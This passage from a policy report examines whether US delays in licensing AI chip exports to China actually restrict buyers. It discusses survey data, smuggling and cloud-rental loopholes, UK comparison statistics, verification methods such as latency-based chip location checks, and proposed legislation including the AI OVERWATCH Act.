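The argument weakens when a premise is only partly true. Suppose BIS delays 1,000 chips, 600 of them for buyers that worry US officials, and 300 of those 600 never arrive. If the buyers replace 150 of the missing chips with other products and get another 30 through smugglers, the delay leaves them permanently short by 120 chips, or 12 percent of the 1,000 delayed.

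### Which sales wait

Applications for China take longer than the rest, so the delay falls partly on sensitive sales. But it also affects other sales, such as those to allies, for which chip makers reported average waits of 76 days in early 2025.

Some of the delayed licences are "deemed export" licences, which a company needs to release controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. About a third of the companies in Zheng's survey cited delays with these licences, and some said they had trouble recruiting foreign nationals and staffing research projects. A few of these cases may be as sensitive as a chip sale, but the delays hinder research in the United States.

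### Late chips and lost sales

In the CSIS survey, 54 percent of companies had lost business or contracts because of licensing delays. Several had stopped pursuing some opportunities because they could not predict how long a review would take.

The 54 percent figure probably means 14 of 26 companies, and it doesn't show what share of delayed sales fell through. The dollar figures don't show this either, because they measure delayed exports, many of which may still ship. Among the companies that disclosed an amount, 76 percent had more than $10 million of exports delayed. One reported $600 million, and another reported $6.5 billion, which CSIS treats as an extreme outlier.

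If chips only arrive late, the buyer's shortfall shrinks over time as a share of its total supply. Suppose a company orders 10,000 chips a month and every order starts taking six months longer. It receives nothing for six months and then 10,000 chips a month. Its total stays 60,000 chips below what it would have been without the delay. That shortfall is half of the undelayed total after one year and a sixth after three.

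Buyers can reduce the gap by ordering earlier, and exporters by applying earlier. CSIS found that 85 percent of companies now allow for licensing delays when they plan sales. A six-month shortfall could still matter to a company trying to train a model before its competitors do.

### Substitutes

When an American company loses a sale to a competitor, the buyer still gets the product. In Zheng's survey, 73 percent of companies said they had lost sales to Chinese competitors because of licence delays, and 55 percent said they had lost sales to other foreign competitors. These findings suggest that delays hurt exporters, but they are also evidence against the claim that delays keep technology from buyers.

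Foreign alternatives seem to be common. Zheng reports that 82 percent of companies had pending licences for items comparable to products from non-US suppliers. In the CSIS survey, 88 percent said foreign competitors made comparable products, most often in China (65 percent) or the European Union (52 percent).

These results deserve some caution. Zheng's percentages may come from as few as eleven companies, since they all correspond to whole numbers out of eleven. Exporters also decide for themselves what counts as comparable, and they have an interest in showing that the controls achieve little. Foreign competitors may face delays too. In the CSIS survey, 39 percent of companies said their competitors were subject to comparable controls, and 43 percent said their competitors were not.

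In its annual report for fiscal 2025, BIS acknowledges "a lack of alignment" between US controls and those of some allies, particularly on chipmaking equipment. If a Chinese factory can order a similar machine from Japan or the Netherlands, a slow US review may change only which country's supplier makes the sale.

AI chips are harder to replace than most of the products in these surveys. According to Khawam, Huawei's processors still perform well below Nvidia's, and Huawei can make far fewer of them. In January 2026 Alibaba's top AI scientist gave at most a 20 percent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, mainly because of the shortage of computing power.

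The shortage also limits how far substitution can help China as a whole. If Chinese factories already sell every AI chip they can make, a company that buys Huawei chips instead of waiting for H200s takes them from another Chinese company, and China still has less computing power in total. But over several years, the extra orders could help Huawei pay for more production, which is the result Sacks wants to avoid. Beijing may encourage such orders whatever BIS does, since it has reportedly required companies to buy domestic chips alongside imported ones.

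### Smuggling, subsidiaries and rented chips

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to export $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. One defendant, Yih-Shyan Liaw, was a co-founder and board member of Super Micro, a US manufacturer. BIS calls this the largest chip smuggling case ever.

If a complete server costs $40,000 for each AI chip in it, an assumed price, $2.5 billion would buy about 62,500 chips:

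$2,500,000,000 ÷ $40,000 = 62,500

That is similar to the roughly 50,000 H200s that large Chinese internet companies may have obtained under licence. The comparison is loose, because no court has yet tested the allegations and the servers may have contained several kinds of chip. But it shows that licensing figures alone could leave out a large part of what reaches China.

The defendants also allegedly deceived inspectors. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), they set up non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment they had already sent to China. One defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

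The indictment came only two months after BIS introduced case-by-case review, so most of the alleged exports probably took place under stricter policies. A long wait could give buyers another reason to use smugglers, who might deliver sooner. There is no public evidence that BIS's delays have had this effect.

**Subsidiaries abroad.** The licence requirement for sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries works only if the seller can find out who owns the buyer. Resales make this harder. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and server makers are not liable for what a distributor's customers do with the chips unless these companies know of a planned diversion, though they must look into warning signs. The foreign resellers are liable, but US prosecutors must have them extradited before trying them.

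Throughout the years for which BIS has published processing times, a Chinese company could legally rent computing power in another country while it waited for a licence. Representative Josh Gottheimer complained that adversaries could avoid the controls by "simply renting what they can't buy", according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). His bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse voluntarily.

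BIS's November 2026 rule closes much of this route, although a Chinese company may still be able to rent from several unconnected data centres that are each below the rule's limit. A long wait for a licence could therefore restrict Chinese buyers more in 2027 than it did in 2025.

### Does the wait pay for scrutiny?

Exporters argue that delay mostly harms sales to friendly countries and adds nothing to security. Companies in the CSIS survey that knew about foreign licensing said most allied governments finish reviews within 60 days, while US reviews take six to 12 months or longer. The delays had damaged existing customer relationships for 62 percent of companies, and some customers were looking for suppliers that need no US licence.

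Delay could even reduce security. A fifth of the companies told CSIS that they were restructuring to avoid items in certain control categories. If some of them move production beyond the reach of US rules, BIS will have less control over those products.

The argument for long reviews is that careful checks take time. CSIS itself calls rigorous review of sensitive exports "deeply necessary", and the Super Micro case suggests that a quick look at the paperwork may not be enough. On this view, a nine-month review is worthwhile if officials use the time to find out who will really use the chips.

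BIS's end-use checks give some idea of how much of the wait is spent on verification. BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, but according to its annual report, only 54 were pre-licence checks. The other 1,786, or 97 percent, took place after shipment, so they could not have lengthened a review.

Even if each of the 54 checks had taken a full year, an absurdly long time, they would have made up only about one percent of BIS's processing days in 2025:

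(54 × 365) ÷ (30,500 × 62) ≈ 1 percent

Officials also verify applications by tracing owners, reading intelligence and questioning exporters. BIS does not publish how long any of that takes, so the one percent figure does not show how much of their time goes to verification. Visits to buyers would matter more for AI chips if BIS concentrated them there, but the annual report does not break them down by item. Still, the figures offer little evidence that reviews are long because inspectors are visiting buyers.

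The case for scrutiny is strongest for buyers such as New Matrix, about which reviewers could find little public information. It is much weaker when a routine sale to an ally is delayed because BIS has not assigned an officer. To tell the two apart, BIS would have to record how long officials work on each application and how long it sits untouched.

### Better measures

Several other measures would show more about whether a control binds than an average processing time does.

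| Measure | What it would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Processing time by item and destination | Whether the wait falls on AI chips for China or on sales to allies | Whether officials used the time to check the sale |
| Age of pending applications | Long holds that averages of completed cases leave out | Why BIS has not decided |
| Chips requested, approved and delivered | How many licensed chips reach buyers | Smuggled and rented chips, and who held back the rest |
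| Results of end-use checks | Whether chips stay with the approved user | Diversion at sites that inspectors do not visit |

Deliveries are the closest measure of effective control, but they do not show who is responsible for it. Few of the H200s that BIS approved have reached mainland China, partly because Beijing has limited imports, so a low delivery figure does not prove that US licensing was strict.

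Requested volumes can also be misleading. The value of goods under standard UK export licences fell from £143.0 billion in 2024 to £13.9 billion in 2025, although the number of decisions fell by only 4 percent. The UK government's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026) explains that some exporters apply for far more than they expect to ship, to avoid exceeding their licence limit.

End-use checks would say more if BIS chose some sites at random. When inspectors choose only suspicious sites, the share of failed checks does not show how common diversion is overall. If they visited 300 randomly chosen sites and found no diversion, they could be 95 percent confident that it affected no more than about one percent of sites:

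3 ÷ 300 = 1 percent

The 3 comes from a standard statistical shortcut for samples with no failures. The estimate would be too low if companies fooled the inspectors, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did.

### The UK's quarterly statistics

The UK publishes licensing statistics every quarter. Its latest commentary, from August 2026, covers January to March and gives separate figures for the two computer systems it is using during a changeover.

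| Standard licence applications, first quarter of 2026 | Older system | Newer system | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed within 20 working days | 55% | 66% | 70% |
| Closed within 60 working days | 78% | 92% | 99% |
| Median processing time | 18 days | 16 days | – |

The newer system is the better guide because it handled about ten times as many applications. The medians appear to be in working days, so 16 days is a little over three weeks. The UK government issued 96 percent of the licences it decided on and refused 4 percent.

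The UK reports that 8 percent of applications on its newer system took longer than 60 working days, which is about 84 calendar days and close to the US limit of 90. BIS publishes no such share. Its 62-day average is not directly comparable with the UK figures, because it is a mean and the two countries license different mixes of goods.

The UK government attributes its missed targets to more complex cases (especially for dual-use goods), the expansion of sanctions, and the move to a new computer system. BIS has probably faced the first two as well.

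The UK's export licensing statistics would not settle the questions about AI chips, although the UK government's *Israel export control licensing data* (2026) says that no other country's export control system is this transparent this often. The statistics include figures for each country, such as the 622 licences for China in 2025, but the commentary gives processing times only by type of licence. Those times also cover only closed applications, which is one of the main weaknesses of BIS's average.

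Governments can also publish figures by type of item, as Australia does. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Export Controls Summary Report* (2026) lists four permits for electronics and one for computers between April and June 2026. Numbers this small could let competitors guess who received a permit, so BIS has a reason to combine the smallest groups.

### Proposals for faster and clearer reviews

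CSIS makes four recommendations:

- **Enforce the time limits.** An oversight body would monitor them through a live dashboard or a quarterly report, without seeing the sensitive contents of applications.
- **Match staff to the work.** BIS would hire more licensing officers with expertise in semiconductors and let career staff decide more of the routine cases.
- **Keep applicants informed.** Exporters would receive automatic status updates and clearer reasons for delays, and BIS would regularly publish overall processing times.
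- **Talk to industry again.** BIS would revive its technical advisory committees and set up formal ways for companies to comment on licensing.

Enforcing the limits could backfire if the oversight body excluded the same days as the current rules. Officials could meet the deadline by asking another question, which stops the clock, or by returning the application, which resets it. The body would need to track the exporter's whole wait, including resubmissions.

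Hiring would cost money, and new officers need time to learn a technical field. Letting career staff decide more cases could help sooner, but BIS's leaders would have to give up some of the control they have taken over individual licences.

Status updates take little effort, but detailed reasons for a delay carry more risk. They could warn a front company that reviewers had identified it, or reveal a US position in trade talks. BIS could avoid most of that risk by telling exporters only that an application was waiting for a policy decision.

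Advisory committees give officials technical knowledge they may lack, but their members include companies that want licences. BIS has reportedly stopped most of its work with these committees since 2025. In Zheng's survey, half the companies named the lack of meetings as a problem.

CSIS considers the problems mainly administrative and thinks BIS can solve them with its existing powers. That seems right for unassigned applications and unanswered calls. It is less convincing for licences held up by trade talks, because more staff would not speed up those decisions.

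### The 2025 reporting law

Congress has already required BIS to report more about some licences. H.R. 1316, which President Trump signed in 2025, requires a yearly report to two congressional committees on applications to supply certain companies in countries under a US arms embargo. These are companies on the Entity List or the Military End-User List, another BIS blacklist. According to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025), the report must give the exporter, the buyer, the item, its value, the date of submission and BIS's decision, as well as the date, place and result of any end-use checks.

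The list does not include the date of the decision, so Congress will know when an exporter applied and what BIS decided, but may not be able to work out how long the review took. Adding that date for each application would fix this with almost no extra work.

The law also does not cover most H200 sales. Case-by-case review already excludes military users and companies on the Entity List, so BIS would have little reason to include H200 sales in the report. The law does not cover the Defense Department's separate list of Chinese military companies, which includes Tencent and Alibaba.

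BIS must keep the details confidential unless a full committee decides that withholding them is "contrary to the national interest". This protects companies' business secrets but means outsiders will see only overall statistics. Akin Gump add that Congress could already request all of this information. The law's main benefit is that BIS must now supply it every year without being asked.

### Checking where chips are and who uses them

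Avellar and Grunewald examine checks that the US could introduce within about a year. They rate on-site inspections as highly effective but too expensive for routine use. Video inspections cost less but are easier to fake, including with AI-generated footage. Checks of shipping documents would mostly catch less sophisticated smugglers, because documents can be forged.

A cheaper option is to estimate a chip's location from how quickly it answers a message. A trusted server sends a request, the chip proves its identity in its reply, and the server measures the time between the two. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the longest possible distance is

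distance = round-trip time × 200 km ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is no more than 500 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 45 milliseconds. The method could therefore show, without an on-site inspection, that a chip registered in Singapore was not in Beijing.

The method does not work for a chip that is switched off in a warehouse or on a ship, and it cannot identify the user. To identify users, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that exporters use specialised tools to search company records for hidden owners, and that auditors compare the computing power a cloud company provides with what its customers say they need. They consider ownership searches useful before a sale but unsuitable for monitoring afterwards.

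Inspectors also need to know how many chips to expect. BIS's ordinary record-keeping rules do not require buyers to keep inventory logs, so the agency's files show how many chips exporters have shipped to a site but not how many should be there now. BIS already requires such logs from data centres in one special authorisation programme and could extend the requirement to others.

Avellar and Grunewald say that even the $450 million BIS requested for fiscal 2027 would not fully close its resource gap. They propose that private auditors do much of the checking, but BIS has no system for accrediting them. Companies would have to pay much of the cost, and auditors might be reluctant to report the exporters who pay them.

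Better checks after shipment could shorten some reviews. If reviewers mainly fear that a buyer in Malaysia will send its chips to China, they could approve the sale on condition that the buyer accepts location checks. Such checks would help less with a sale to China itself, because the main worry there is who will use the chips, and the US could do little to recover them.

### The AI Overwatch Act

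The US Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* would give lawmakers a direct role in chip licensing by adding a new section to ECRA. Representative Mast introduced it in December 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. Khawam describes how that version would work:

- For chips such as the H200, the Commerce Department would have to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving a licence for China or another country of concern. During the summer recess the period would be 60 days.
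- Congress could block the sale by passing a joint resolution, which the president could veto.
- Commerce would have to refuse licences for more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's top Blackwell models. It would also have to refuse any new chip that reached the bill's lower computing thresholds and first went on the market after January 1, 2026.
- Existing licences for the covered chips would end, and Commerce could not grant new ones until 14 days after the administration had sent Congress a strategy for keeping the US lead in AI.
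- Qualifying US cloud companies could send chips they own to most other countries without some of the usual licences.

The notice period would make reviews longer without requiring any more checking. An application that took BIS's average of 62 days would take 92. But Congress would learn about each sale before BIS approved it, instead of months afterwards as with the H200 records.

The notice to Congress would probably block few sales. The bill copies a procedure that Congress has used for major arms sales since the 1970s, and Khawam reports that lawmakers have introduced about 300 resolutions against such sales, none of which stopped a sale. Lawmakers have more influence in informal talks before the official notice, when the State Department usually waits for senior committee members to drop their objections. Khawam doubts that such cooperation would develop with an administration that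 opposes the bill's purpose.

A ban on the strongest chips would be clearer and would save BIS from reviewing applications. Khawam objects that a ban written into law can outlast the reasons for it. A ban also does nothing about smuggling by itself, so it would tighten nominal control immediately but would tighten effective control only as far as BIS could enforce it.

Supporters say the bill would also speed up some exports. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation praised it for combining oversight with "faster exports to trusted allies", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. Faster exports would address part of the exporters' complaint, but the exemption covers cloud companies that keep control of their chips, not companies that sell them.

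By July 2026 senators had shortened the ban on the most advanced chips from two years to 18 months, according to an article on Senator Jim Banks' website. On December 8 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which would give Congress power over advanced chip exports and make businesses track their chips. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) cites McGuire as saying that the text would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access. The House could vote on the bill as early as that week.
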